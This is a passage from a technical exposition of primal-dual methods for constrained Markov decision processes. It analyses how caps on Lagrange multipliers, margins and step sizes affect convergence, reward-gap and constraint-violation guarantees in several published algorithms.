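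The region's shape determines how the penalty combines the shortfalls. Let s_i = max(0, b_i − V_{g_i}(π)) be the shortfall in constraint i. In the box, the minimum of the Lagrangian sets the multiplier of every violated constraint to U, which gives

V_r(π) − U Σ_i s_i.

In the ball, the minimising vector has length R and points in the direction of the shortfalls, which gives

V_r(π) − R √(Σ_i s_i²).

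Restricting the multipliers to the box gives the same solutions as the constrained problem if U exceeds every component of an optimal multiplier vector. Restricting them to the ball also does if R exceeds the length of such a vector. Chen and colleagues measure the violation by the same square root, and their bound on it has the slack r in the denominator, where the bound for one constraint has U − λ*.

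The shape can matter when there are many constraints. In the earlier example with ten constraints, bounding each multiplier by 10 gives a box in which the multipliers can add up to 100. A ball of radius 10 limits the sum to 10√10, about 32, and still contains the optimal vector, whose length is √10, about 3.2.

### Where the margin comes from

Every cap from the worst-case formula requires a known positive lower bound on the margin. Maximising V_g alone can supply this bound, as in Jain and colleagues' method.

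Zhou and colleagues avoid this requirement in a second algorithm, which is designed to satisfy the constraint in each episode instead of on average. Within an episode, the algorithm tries larger and larger multipliers until a pessimistic estimate of the policy's utility return reaches the threshold. If no policy reaches it, the search stops at K^{1/4}, where K is the total number of episodes. This cap is larger than the worst-case bound 1/ξ once K exceeds 1/ξ⁴, which is 10,000 episodes for a margin of 0.1 and 100 million for a margin of 0.01. Their bound on the total violation therefore includes a separate term of order 1/ξ⁴.

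## How does the bound lead to guarantees on reward and violation?

A policy that violates the constraint can earn more than V*, so a small reward gap does not rule out a large violation. Convergence proofs first bound a weighted sum of the two, then use the bound on λ* to bound the violation alone. In the proof for NPG-PD, the bound on λ* has no other use, and the cap on the multiplier is unnecessary. Other proofs rely on the cap, and their guarantees depend on its size.

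### The convergence theorem for NPG-PD

Ding and colleagues run NPG-PD for T rounds with exact returns and advantages, starting from the uniform policy and λ_0 = 0. With n actions, the step sizes are η₁ = 2 ln n for the policy and η₂ = 2(1−γ)/√T for the multiplier. Their Theorem 9 bounds two averages over the rounds:

(1/T) Σ_t (V* − V_r(π_t)) ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)² √T)

max(0, (1/T) Σ_t (b − V_g(π_t))) ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)² √T).

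The first average is the reward gap and the second is the violation. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, and only the violation bound depends on the margin.

Because occupancy measures can be averaged, a single policy π̂ has exactly the average reward and utility returns. The theorem gives no guarantee for the last policy, and in the average, rounds above the threshold can offset rounds below it.

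### The policy updates

The proof first compares each round's policy with an optimal policy π*, using that round's multiplier:

(1/T) Σ_t [V* − V_r(π_t) + λ_t (V_g(π*) − V_g(π_t))] ≤ ln n/(η₁T) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1−γ)³.

It starts from the performance difference lemma. The difference between the returns of two policies is 1/(1−γ) times an average advantage, where the first policy determines the states and actions and the second determines the advantages. Each bracket above is therefore 1/(1−γ) times the average of the combined advantage A(s, a) over the states and actions of π*. Taking logarithms in the policy update gives

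η₁ A(s, a)/(1−γ) = ln( π_{t+1}(a | s) / π_t(a | s) ) + ln Z_t(s).

Averaged over the actions of π*, the first term on the right is how much the update reduces the relative entropy between π* and the current policy. These reductions add up to at most the initial relative entropy, which is at most ln n when the initial policy is uniform. The term ln n/(η₁T) comes from this limit.

The term ln Z_t(s) is never negative. Its average is at most η₁/(1−γ) times the increase in V_r + λ_t V_g from one round to the next, where both returns start from the states that π* visits. The reward increases telescope, so they sum to at most 1/(1−γ) and contribute at most 1/((1−γ)²T).

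The utility increases would also telescope if the multiplier were constant. Because it changes, the proof uses summation by parts, which leaves two terms, λ_T V_g(π_T)/T and the average of |λ_{t+1} − λ_t| V_g(π_{t+1}). The multiplier changes by at most η₂/(1−γ) per step, so λ_T is at most η₂T/(1−γ). Each term is then at most η₂/(1−γ)², and together they contribute 2η₂/(1−γ)³.

Bounding λ_T with the cap instead would make the first piece shrink like 1/T rather than 1/√T, but with a factor of 1/ξ. Ding and colleagues bound λ_T using only the step size, which keeps the margin ξ out of the reward guarantee.

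### The multiplier updates

The next part of the proof follows the distance between λ_t and a fixed number λ in the interval. Projecting the updated multiplier onto an interval that contains λ cannot increase its distance to λ, so

(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² + 2η₂ (λ_t − λ)(b − V_g(π_t)) + η₂²/(1−γ)².

Summing over the rounds, dropping the final squared distance and using λ_0 = 0 gives

(1/T) Σ_t (λ − λ_t)(b − V_g(π_t)) ≤ λ²/(2η₂T) + η₂/(2(1−γ)²).

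Now add this to the inequality from the policy updates. The terms with λ_t combine into λ_t (V_g(π*) − b), which is nonnegative because π* satisfies the constraint, so we can drop it. In terms of the averaged policy, the result is

V* − V_r(π̂) + λ (b − V_g(π̂)) ≤ E + λ²/(2η₂T),

where E collects the terms that do not contain λ. With the chosen step sizes,

E = 1/(2T) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 4/((1−γ)²√T) + 1/((1−γ)√T).

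Setting λ = 0 proves the first half of the theorem. The four terms add up to at most 6.5/((1−γ)²√T), and the theorem rounds the constant 6.5 up to 7. The margin does not appear in this bound because the interval contains 0 whatever the margin is.

For the second half, let C = 2/((1−γ)ξ), which is the upper end of the algorithm's interval. If π̂ misses the threshold, set λ = C; otherwise set λ = 0. Both cases give

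V* − V_r(π̂) + C · max(0, b − V_g(π̂)) ≤ δ, with δ = E + C²/(2η₂T).

In other words, the penalised return of π̂, with C as the penalty per unit of shortfall, is within δ of V*.

### From the combined bound to the violation

The combined bound limits the violation to δ/C when the reward gap is nonnegative, but the gap can be negative. In the two-action example, always taking A has a reward gap of −0.8 and a violation of 0.4. For C = 2, the weighted sum is zero, as in the earlier tie, so the combined bound holds even with δ = 0 although the violation is still 0.4.

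Lemma 4 of Ding and colleagues, the bound on the shortfall that justified doubling the cap, rules this out for larger weights: if C ≥ 2λ*, the violation is at most 2δ/C. A policy with violation s meets the threshold b − s, so the price inequality gives

V_r(π) ≤ v(−s) ≤ V* + λ*s.

The reward gap is therefore at least −λ*s, and the combined bound becomes (C − λ*) s ≤ δ, where C − λ* is at least C/2.

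The inequality is tight for the policy that always takes A, whose reward gap of −0.8 equals −λ*s. With C = 20, this policy's weighted sum is 7.2, and dividing by C − λ* = 18 gives the true violation of 0.4. The simpler formula 2δ/C gives 0.72.

In the preprint by Ding and colleagues, this proof wrongly derives V_r(π) ≤ v(−s) from V_r(π) ≤ V*, which can be false when π violates the constraint. The inequality V_r(π) ≤ v(−s) still holds, because v(−s) is the maximum over a set of policies that includes π. Jain and colleagues use this argument in their version of the lemma, which states the sharper bound δ/(C − λ*) for every C above λ*.

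The lemma requires C = 2/((1−γ)ξ) to be at least 2λ*, which the worst-case bound on λ* guarantees. The violation is then at most (1−γ)ξδ, and substituting the step sizes gives the rate in the theorem.

### Which steps need the bound or the cap?

| Step | Main reason it holds | Bound on λ* or cap |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality from the policy updates | Form of the natural gradient step; small multiplier steps | Neither |
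| Comparison of λ_t with a fixed λ | Projection does not increase the distance to λ | Neither, but λ must lie in the interval |
| Reward gap, with λ = 0 | V_g(π*) ≥ b | Neither |
| Combined bound, with λ = C | The same comparison | Neither, but a cap must be at least C |
| Replacing the averages by one policy | Occupancy measures form a convex set | Neither |
| Violation at most 2δ/C | Strong duality and C ≥ 2λ* | Bound on λ* |

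The cap, if the algorithm has one, enters the proof only through the condition that it is at least C, the number the proof uses for comparison. Projecting onto [0, ∞) removes this condition. The projection still sets negative multipliers to zero, never increases the distance to a nonnegative λ and never makes a multiplier step longer, so every line of the proof holds with the same constants.

Without the cap, the algorithm can also run when the margin ξ is unknown, because neither step size depends on ξ. The margin then appears only in the analysis. This conclusion assumes exact returns and advantages, and softmax policies with one parameter per state-action pair.

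The proof even shows that the multiplier stays bounded without a cap. Keep the final squared distance that we dropped earlier, and set λ = λ*. The left-hand side of the combined inequality becomes V* − L(π̂, λ*), which is nonnegative by strong duality. Hence

(λ_T − λ*)² ≤ λ*² + 2η₂TE ≤ λ*² + 28/(1−γ).

The same calculation applies if we stop at any earlier round while keeping the step sizes, so throughout the run

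λ_t ≤ λ* + √(λ*² + 28/(1−γ)).

For the two-action example with γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 18.9. The published cap at this threshold is 20, so the multiplier never reaches it, and the capped and uncapped algorithms produce the same policies. The earlier run that reached its cap used a cap of 3 and much larger steps.

### Where the factor 1/ξ enters

With the step sizes of Theorem 9, the term C²/(2η₂T) equals 1/((1−γ)³ξ²√T). Lemma 4 multiplies it by (1−γ)ξ, which leaves

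1/((1−γ)²ξ√T).

The theorem rounds the coefficient up to 2. All other terms in the violation bound are proportional to ξ, so the factor 1/ξ comes only from comparing the multiplier with a number as large as C.

But C is a choice made in the proof. Any number above λ* will do, as long as it does not exceed a cap. It gives

violation ≤ (E + C²/(2η₂T)) / (C − λ*).

If λ* is much smaller than its worst-case bound, a smaller C gives a much better guarantee for the same algorithm. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, E is at most 700/√T and the other term in the numerator is 2.5C²/√T. With C = 20, the violation is at most 1,700/(18√T), or about 94/√T. The table compares this with the published bound at three thresholds, all in discounted units. The last two columns give the coefficients of 1/√T.

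| Threshold | Margin of B | Bound in Theorem 9 | Bound with C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 600 | 94 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 2,040 | 94 |
| 4.99 | 0.01 | 20,004 | 94 |

The last column does not change because λ* is 2 at all three thresholds. A small margin therefore weakens the published guarantee even when it need not increase the algorithm's violation. The proof cannot use C = 20 for every CMDP, because λ* may be as large as 1/((1−γ)ξ).

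### A guarantee that depends on the cap

Theorem 3.1 of Jain and colleagues applies to any method of updating the policy and the multiplier that keeps λ_t in [0, U], where U > λ*. It treats the two updates as separate online learning problems and measures each by its regret, the total shortfall against a fixed alternative.

The policy's regret R_p adds up, over all rounds, how much higher the combined Q-values are for the actions of π* than for those of π_t, averaged over the states that π* visits. The multiplier's regret against a fixed λ is

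R(λ) = Σ_t (λ_t − λ)(V_g(π_t) − b).

With exact Q-values, the theorem states that

reward gap ≤ [ R_p/(1−γ) + R(0) ] / T

violation ≤ [ R_p/(1−γ) + R(U) ] / ((U − λ*) T).

The proof has the same outline as before: a combined inequality, a comparison with 0 or U, and the lemma on violation. The difference lies in how one bounds R_p. The combined Q-values can be as large as (1+U)/(1−γ), and standard regret bounds grow with the size of these numbers. For the multiplicative policy update with suitable step sizes, Jain and colleagues obtain

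R_p ≤ (1+U) √(2T ln n) / (1−γ).

Their coin-betting version also has a factor 1 + U in its bound on R_p. In this version, both bounds are infinite without the cap.

NPG-PD avoids the factor because the Q-values come from the agent's own policy. Each policy update improves the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, so the proof only has to account for changes in the multiplier, not its size. The general regret argument cannot use this improvement because it allows the Q-values to vary arbitrarily within their range.

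The leading factor in Jain and colleagues' reward guarantee is therefore 1 + U, and in their violation guarantee it is (1 + U)/(U − λ*). Buckley and colleagues face a similar trade-off when they solve the MDP exactly in each round. To bring both errors below a given target, their theorem requires a number of rounds proportional to

U² (1 + 1/(U − λ*)²),

where λ* stands for the largest optimal multiplier if there are several constraints. For λ* = 2, the factors are as follows:

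| Cap U | Reward: 1 + U | Violation: (1 + U)/(U − 2) | Rounds in Buckley and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.1 | 31 | 445 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 21 | 1.17 | 401 |
| 200 | 201 | 1.02 | 40,001 |

Raising the cap strengthens the violation guarantee but weakens the reward guarantee. Going from 2.1 to 4 cuts the violation factor by more than nine tenths and increases the reward factor by less than two thirds. As the cap rises further, the violation factor never falls below 1, while the reward factor grows without limit. The number of rounds in the last column is smallest at a cap of about 3.3. Using the worst-case bound to set the cap at 20 instead requires more than 20 times as many rounds, and setting it at 200 requires more than 2,000 times as many.

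Jain and colleagues cap the multiplier at U = 2/((1−γ)ζ), where ζ is the largest margin. With this cap, the reward guarantee grows as 1/ζ, but the violation guarantee does not, because dividing by U − λ* cancels the growth of 1 + U. In Theorem 9, by contrast, only the violation guarantee contains a factor of 1/ξ.

The multiplier's step size accounts for much of the difference. Jain and colleagues make it proportional to U, so the term U²/(2η₂T) grows only linearly in U, and dividing by U − λ* removes the growth. NPG-PD's step size does not depend on its cap C, so the same term grows as C². Jain and colleagues treat ζ as a constant when they compare the two methods, and they conclude that their reward bound is worse by a factor of 1/(1−γ) and that their violation bound has the same order. Their comparison therefore omits how the bounds depend on ζ, which is the main difference when the margin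 is very small.

The table's ranking of guarantees does not show how well the algorithms perform. In gridworld experiments, Jain and colleagues find that gradient descent-ascent performs poorly with the theoretical step sizes. Dividing the gradients by their theoretical maximum also works badly in the coin-betting method, because the actual gradients are much smaller.

### Removing the remaining violation

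Both theorems allow a small average violation. Ding and colleagues show that the algorithm can remove it by using a slightly higher threshold, b + τ with τ below ξ/2. If the algorithm runs long enough that the averaged policy falls short of b + τ by at most τ, that policy satisfies the original constraint.

The bound on the multiplier also limits the cost of this change. The Slater policy still clears the higher threshold by at least ξ/2, so every optimal multiplier of the new problem is at most 2/((1−γ)ξ). Lowering the threshold back to b would raise the optimal reward by at most τ times that multiplier. Tightening the constraint therefore costs at most

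2τ / ((1−γ)ξ)

in reward. In normalised units, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.41 in the two-action example has a guaranteed cost of at most 0.2. The actual cost is 0.02, since λ* = 2.

The same calculation explains why exact feasibility requires more samples in Buckley and colleagues' bounds. The number of samples grows as 1/((1−γ)³ε²) if they allow violations up to ε, and as 1/((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) if they allow none. To keep the reward loss near ε, the threshold can rise by only about (1−γ)ζε, and the estimates must be accurate to that amount. Replacing ε by (1−γ)ζε in the first rate gives the second, apart from its dependence on the number of constraints.

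### How much reward can violations gain?

The inequality behind Lemma 4, that the reward gap is at least −λ*s, concerns expected returns. Yu and colleagues prove a version for the rewards and utilities that an agent actually collects over T steps in the average-reward setting. Let Regret be the sum of J* − r_t and Violation the sum of b − g_t, where r_t and g_t are the reward and utility at step t. With probability at least 1 − p,

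Regret ≥ −λ* · Violation − H √(2T ln(1/p)) − H.

H is the difference between the largest and smallest values of a function h on the states. This function describes how favourable each state is under the combined reward r + λ*(g − b). By strong duality, the best long-run average of the combined reward is J*. The optimality equation for average-reward MDPs then gives, for every state and action,

J* − r(s, a) ≥ −λ* (b − g(s, a)) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

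Yu and colleagues sum this inequality along the agent's path. Apart from random fluctuations, the terms in h telescope to the difference between the final and initial values, which is at least −H. The fluctuations produce the √T term.

They also prove an upper bound of the form

Regret + λ · Violation ≤ Δ for every λ between 0 and 2/ξ,

where Δ grows as T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors. Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret. Setting λ = 2/ξ and inserting the lower bound on regret leaves (2/ξ − λ*) · Violation on the left. Since λ* is at most 1/ξ, the violation is at most ξ times the sum of Δ and a term of order √T.

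*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* uses the lower bound on regret for an algorithm that has no multiplier to cap. The agent instead tracks its total violation and incurs a penalty that eventually rises by 2/ξ per unit. The analysis shows that regret plus the final penalty is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Each further unit of violation reduces the lower bound through λ* by at most 1/ξ, so it adds at least 2/ξ − 1/ξ = 1/ξ to the bound on the sum. The violation is therefore also of order √T. Using only the trivial bound that regret is at least −T, which holds because rewards lie between 0 and 1, would still allow a violation proportional to T.

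In the paper's experiments over 32,000 steps, an earlier algorithm by Chen, Jain and Luo collected more reward than the constrained optimum, and its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps, T. The lower bound implies that, with high probability, an agent can beat the optimum by an amount proportional to T only if its violation also grows in proportion to T.

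## What fails without the interval, and what can replace it?

Without a cap, the general regret proof can bound the multiplier only by the size and number of its steps, and the resulting guarantee does not improve with more rounds. The multiplier may still stay small, because when it is far above the worst-case bound, a policy that responds well to it exceeds the threshold and the multiplier falls. A proof based on this effect has to show that the policy responds quickly enough.

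### A multiplier limited only by its step size

In normalised units, each round changes the multiplier by at most the step size η. An uncapped multiplier that starts at zero is therefore at most ηT after T rounds, which is √T for the usual step size of 1/√T.

In the two-action example, Jain and colleagues' general proof bounds the policy's regret by (1+U)√(2T ln 2), where U is the largest value the multiplier can take. If U is √T, the bound is more than 1.17T. The table gives the bound per round for a cap of 20 and for two uncapped step sizes.

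| Rounds T | Cap of 20 | No cap, η = 1/√T | No cap, η = T^(−3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 1.18 | 0.038 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0025 | 1.18 | 0.012 |

The reward gap can never exceed 1, so the bounds in the third column guarantee nothing, however long the algorithm runs.

The last column shows that smaller multiplier steps preserve part of the guarantee. With η = T^(−3/4), the multiplier cannot exceed T^(1/4), and the policy's regret per round shrinks like T^(−1/4). Smaller steps also make the multiplier react more slowly. The term C²/(2ηT), which comes from comparing the multiplier with a fixed number C, becomes C²/(2T^(1/4)). Both parts therefore shrink like T^(−1/4), and the algorithm does not need ξ as an input. However, halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at the usual rate of 1/√T.

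The second algorithm of Zhou and colleagues searches for multipliers only up to K^(1/4) after K episodes. The policies it returns have regret of order K^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the order of (1+K^(1/4))√K.

These calculations describe what the general proof can guarantee, and an algorithm may do better. The published NPG-PD needs ξ to cap its multiplier, but with exact returns its convergence proof also works without the cap. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) removes the cap from the algorithm itself. Its method uses ξ only in the analysis and, with exact returns, achieves a rate of log(T)/T.

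### Estimation errors

An algorithm that learns from samples works with estimated Q-values. Suppose that the estimates for reward and for utility are each wrong by at most e. The combined value Q_r + λQ_g can then be wrong by (1+λ)e. In Jain and colleagues' theorem, these errors add

e · g(U), with g(U) = (1+U)/(1−γ) + U,

to the bound on the reward gap, and e · g(U)/(U − λ*) to the bound on the violation. The first term of g(U) comes from the policy updates, where errors accumulate over the discounted horizon. The second comes from the multiplier updates, which use an estimated utility return.

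Neither addition shrinks with the number of rounds. For the two-action example in discounted units, with γ = 0.9, λ* = 2 and e = 0.01, they are as follows:

| Cap U | Added to the reward gap | Added to the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 22.1 | 0.11 |

Returns here lie between 0 and 10, so at a cap of 200 the reward guarantee is vacuous even though the estimates are accurate to 0.1% of that range. To keep the reward term constant, e has to shrink in proportion to 1/U. Sampling error typically falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so doubling the cap requires about four times as many samples.

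Exploration bonuses also grow with λ. The low-rank algorithm of Liu and colleagues adds the same bonus to the reward and utility estimates, so the combined estimate receives 1 + λ times that bonus. They cap λ at 2H/ξ, so the factor can reach 1 + 2H/ξ. Their regret and violation bounds both contain a factor of 1/ξ.

Optimistic estimates can remove part of the problem. OPDOP, by Ding and colleagues, uses estimates that, with high probability, are never too low. When the proof compares the algorithm's policies with an optimal policy, the error in the utility estimate appears multiplied by λ. Because λ is nonnegative and overestimates enter with a negative sign, the proof can drop this term however large λ is. It could not do so if the estimates could also be too low. The utility errors reappear in the bound on constraint violation, where the proof multiplies them by the comparison number 2H/ξ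 and later divides by it again.

### Step sizes for the policy

The multiplicative policy update is a form of mirror ascent, a gradient method that measures the distance between policies by relative entropy. For a problem with one state, n actions and policy step size η₁, its regret is at most

ln n/η₁ + (η₁/2) Σ_t (1+λ_t)².

The best η₁ balances the two terms, so choosing it requires an estimate of the multipliers before the run begins. Using the cap U as the estimate gives the step size of Jain and colleagues, η₁ = √(2 ln n/T)/(1+U).

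Suppose an algorithm sets η₁ for U = 20 but doesn't cap the multiplier, which spends most of the run near 100. The second term is then about (101/21)² ≈ 23 times its planned size. Setting η₁ for a range of √T from the start avoids this, but then the first term alone is of order T. Step sizes that adapt to the largest combined reward seen so far would remove the need to know the range, although the regret would still grow in proportion to the range.

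The range matters much less when the algorithm solves an entropy-regularised MDP almost exactly in each round. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the inner solver's error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, starting from a value that depends on the size of the combined reward. A range ten times larger therefore adds only a fixed number of iterations. The analysis still relies on projection to keep the combined reward bounded in every round.

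### Confidence bounds for all possible multipliers

With large state spaces, many algorithms estimate the expected value of the next state by linear regression. They take past transitions from (s, a) to s′ and fit a linear function of the features of (s, a) to V(s′). If V is fixed in advance, the random errors average out, and standard inequalities bound the remaining error. But the algorithm computes V from the same transitions, so V may fit their noise.

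The usual solution is to prove the inequality for every value function V that the algorithm could produce. There are infinitely many of these, so the proof uses a finite set, called a cover, such that every possible V is within a small distance ε of a member. Proving the inequality for all members at once makes the width of the confidence bounds depend on the logarithm of the cover's size.

In a CMDP, the policy and the value functions depend on the multiplier λ. Lemma 32 of *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows that the value functions for every λ in an interval [0, C_λ] belong to classes for which the proof constructs covers. Without an upper bound on λ, these classes would also be unbounded.

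The policy must also change gradually with λ. In the two-action example, an agent that always takes the better action for the current multiplier gets a utility return of 0 at λ = 1.99 and 0.5 at λ = 2.01. Because nearly equal multipliers can give very different utility value functions, a fine grid of multipliers would not produce a cover. Liu and colleagues use a softmax policy, which avoids the jump by giving both actions nearly equal probability when their combined values are close.

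How much does a wide range of multipliers cost here? Hong and Tewari use a lemma about softmax policies with d parameters. If the parameter vector has length at most B, the logarithm of the cover's size is at most

d ln(1 + 16B/ε).

The parameters of such a policy grow in proportion to the combined values, so B grows with 1 + λ. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, raising B from 10 to 1,000 increases the logarithm from 97 to 143. Confidence widths typically depend on the square root of this logarithm, which rises by about a fifth. Even a multiplier of order √T would add only about (d/2) ln T to the logarithm. The covering argument therefore needs a limit on the multiplier that is known in advance, but that limit can be loose.

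Liu and colleagues' comparison of regret rates fits this conclusion. For linear MDPs with known features, they list regret of order d^(3/2)H²√K without constraints (Jin and others) and d^(3/2)H²√K/ξ with a constraint (Ghosh and others). The constraint adds only a factor of 1/ξ, which error amplification alone can explain.

OPDOP does not need a cover that depends on λ. It assumes a different linear model, in which the agent knows features of each triple (s, a, s′). Its regression pairs each transition with a value function computed only from earlier episodes, so that function cannot depend on the transition's noise. The cap therefore does not appear in OPDOP's confidence parameter, which is of order √(dH² ln(dT/p)), where p is the failure probability.

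### Drift towards smaller multipliers

The proof of the reward-gap bound also describes how a large multiplier behaves over time. Return to discounted units, and suppose that the policy π_t maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier λ_t. Then

V_r(π_t) + λ_t (V_g(π_t) − b) = D(λ_t) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ_t ξ.

The two reward returns differ by at most 1/(1−γ). Moving them to the right and dividing by λ_t gives

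V_g(π_t) − b ≥ ξ − 1/((1−γ)λ_t).

If λ_t is above 1/((1−γ)ξ), the right-hand side is positive, so the policy exceeds the threshold and the multiplier falls. At twice this value or more, it falls by at least ηξ/2 per round. Below it, the multiplier may rise, but by no more than η/(1−γ) in a single round. An uncapped multiplier that starts at zero therefore satisfies

λ_t ≤ 1/((1−γ)ξ) + η/(1−γ)

throughout the run. The worst-case bound on λ* has become a bound on every multiplier the algorithm uses, and the algorithm does not have to know ξ.

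When each π_t is an exact maximiser, the multiplier falls whenever it exceeds the largest optimal multiplier. This is because V_g(π_t) − b is a subgradient of the convex function D at λ_t, and D increases to the right of its largest minimiser. In the two-action example, the multiplier falls whenever it is above 2, whereas the drift inequality guarantees this only above 10.

The advantage of the drift inequality is that it tolerates errors. If the Lagrangian of π_t is within e_t of its maximum, the same steps give

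V_g(π_t) − b ≥ ξ − (1/(1−γ) + e_t)/λ_t.

A fixed error only raises the level at which the multiplier starts to fall. But the range of the Lagrangian grows with the multiplier, so the error may grow too. If the error e_t equals cλ_t for some constant c, the downward drift remains only when c is smaller than the margin.

A policy that improves by one small step per round can be far from maximising the Lagrangian. In the earlier run with a cap of 3, the multiplier exceeded λ* = 2 in round 2, but the policy did not exceed the threshold until round 8. For such algorithms, a multiplier that is too large has to fall over a window long enough for the policy to catch up, but it need not fall in every round.

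### Drift over a window

To make this precise, we return to normalised units and consider n consecutive rounds, starting at round s. Let R be an upper bound on the policy's regret against the Slater policy in this window:

Σ_t [L(π̄, λ_t) − L(π_t, λ_t)] ≤ R.

Squaring the multiplier update gives

λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² − 2ηλ_t (V_g(π_t) − b) + η².

The product λ_t (V_g(π_t) − b) is the Lagrangian of π_t minus its reward return. Over the window, the Lagrangians add up to at least ξ Σ_t λ_t − R, because π̄ earns a nonnegative reward and exceeds the threshold by at least ξ. The reward returns add up to at most n. Summing the inequality over the window therefore gives

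λ_{s+n}² ≤ λ_s² + 2η (n + R − ξ Σ_t λ_t) + nη².

The multiplier is thus lower at the end of the window than at the start if its average over the window is greater than

(1 + R/n + η/2) / ξ.

When the regret per round, R/n, and the step size are small, this level is close to the worst-case bound 1/ξ. Over a short window, R/n may be large, so the level can be much higher.

Triple-Q, from *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021), replaces the multiplier with a virtual queue, a running total that overestimates the accumulated violation. At each step, the agent chooses its action by combining the reward Q-value, the utility Q-value and the queue. The learning rates for both Q-functions fall as the agent revisits a state-action pair, but the algorithm resets them periodically. Without resets, old experience would increasingly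 dominate the estimates, making them slower to respond to changes in the queue and hence in the policy.

For a table of S states and A actions, Triple-Q's regret over K episodes is of order

H⁴ √(SA) K^(4/5) / ξ,

up to logarithmic factors, and its violation is zero once K is large enough. The algorithm learns neither a model of the transitions nor needs a simulator. In return, its regret per episode shrinks like K^(−1/5), compared with K^(−1/2) for OPDOP.

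### Learners with low regret on every window

A common way to build a primal-dual algorithm is to combine two existing learners, one for the policy and one for the multiplier, each with low regret over the whole run. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) gives an example in which such a pair fails. The paper studies bandits, which are single-state problems, with rewards and constraints that can change over time.

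Their example has three actions and three phases of equal length. The safe action never earns a reward and exceeds the threshold by ξ in every round. In the first two phases, the other two actions meet the threshold exactly. One of them earns a reward of 1 per round in the first phase, the other in the second. In the last phase, both earn nothing and miss the threshold by 1.

Suppose there are 3,000 rounds, the margin is 0.1 and the cap is 1.8. The multiplier is zero in the first two phases, where a learner that always picks the rewarding action collects 2,000. In the last phase, the multiplier stays at 1.8, so each violating round is worth 1.8 · 1.1 = 1.98 less than the safe action. If the learner violates the constraint in all 1,000 rounds of that phase, it loses 1,980, which is less than the 2,000 it gained before. It therefore has no regret over the whole run against any of the three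 actions. The multiplier has no regret either, since it was at its cap whenever there was a violation. Yet the total violation is a third of the number of rounds.

A higher cap reduces the violations but doesn't eliminate them. At a cap of 20, the same 2,000 units of reward can offset about 90 violating rounds, again a fixed share of T, and the two regret conditions don't force the learners to make up for them later.

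The policy learner in this example has very negative regret in the first two phases and large positive regret in the third. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore require both learners to be weakly adaptive, meaning that their regret must be small on every window of consecutive rounds, so that good results in one phase cannot offset violations in another.

The window inequality shows why this also bounds the multiplier. Suppose that the policy's regret on any window is at most C(1+Λ)√T, where Λ is the largest multiplier up to the end of the window. Consider a round in which the multiplier reaches a new record Λ, and compare it with the multiplier n = 2C√T/ξ rounds earlier. (We ignore rounding. If fewer than n rounds have passed, Λ is at most ηn.) Since it is a record, the multiplier has not fallen over this window, so

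ξ Σ_t λ_t ≤ n + C(1+Λ)√T + nη/2.

All multipliers in the window are at least Λ − ηn, and the choice of n makes the regret term equal to nξ(1+Λ)/2. Dividing by n and solving for Λ gives

Λ ≤ 2/ξ + 1 + η/ξ + 4Cη√T/ξ.

With η = 1/√T, the multiplier is therefore at most about (2 + 4C)/ξ + 1 at all times. For ξ = 0.1 and C = 1, the bound is about 61, three times the published cap of 20. Neither the step size nor the policy learner uses ξ, and n appears only in the proof. The calculation assumes that the policy learner's regret grows only in proportion to 1 + Λ, although the learner does not know Λ in advance.

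Once the multiplier has a bound that does not grow with T, the policy's regret is again of order √T. When rewards and constraints come from a fixed distribution, Bernasconi and colleagues obtain regret and violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for suitable learners. They also point out that the learners do not strictly need to be adaptive in this case, because they face the same average game in every round. Another option with a fixed distribution is to spend the first √T rounds estimating ξ and then treat the estimate as the true margin.

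Estimation does not help if the environment can change arbitrarily, because early rounds may be of little use in predicting later ones. In this setting, ξ is the margin that a single safe strategy achieves in every round. The algorithm still keeps the violation sublinear in T, but it guarantees only a fraction ξ/(1+ξ) of the reward that the best fixed strategy could earn without constraints, or one eleventh when ξ = 0.1. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee a larger fraction, so the loss comes from the changing environment and would remain even if ξ were known.

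*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) applies the idea to CMDPs. It proves that the multipliers stay bounded automatically when both learners have low regret on every interval. It cites work by Castiglioni and others as an example of the usual assumption that the algorithm knows the margin. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) requires regret of at most order √T, up to logarithmic factors, on every interval of episodes against any fixed policy. If the margin is known, low regret over the whole run is enough.

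The 2024 algorithm meets the stricter condition by combining policy optimisation with a fixed-share update, which moves a little probability back to every action in each round. Even an action that has performed badly for a long time therefore keeps enough probability for the policy to return to it quickly.

### A pull towards zero

A regulariser can also bound the multiplier. Adding (μ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian, with μ > 0, changes the uncapped update to

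λ_{t+1} = max(0, (1 − ημ)λ_t − η(V_g(π_t) − b)).

Each step shrinks the multiplier by the factor 1 − ημ (for ημ below 1) and then raises it by at most ηb. A multiplier that starts at zero therefore never exceeds b/μ, whatever the policy does and whether or not a Slater policy exists.

The price is a violation that remains even after the algorithm has converged. If the multiplier settles at a positive value λ_μ, the shrinkage ημλ_μ has to cancel the increase from the shortfall, so

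b − V_g(π) = μλ_μ.

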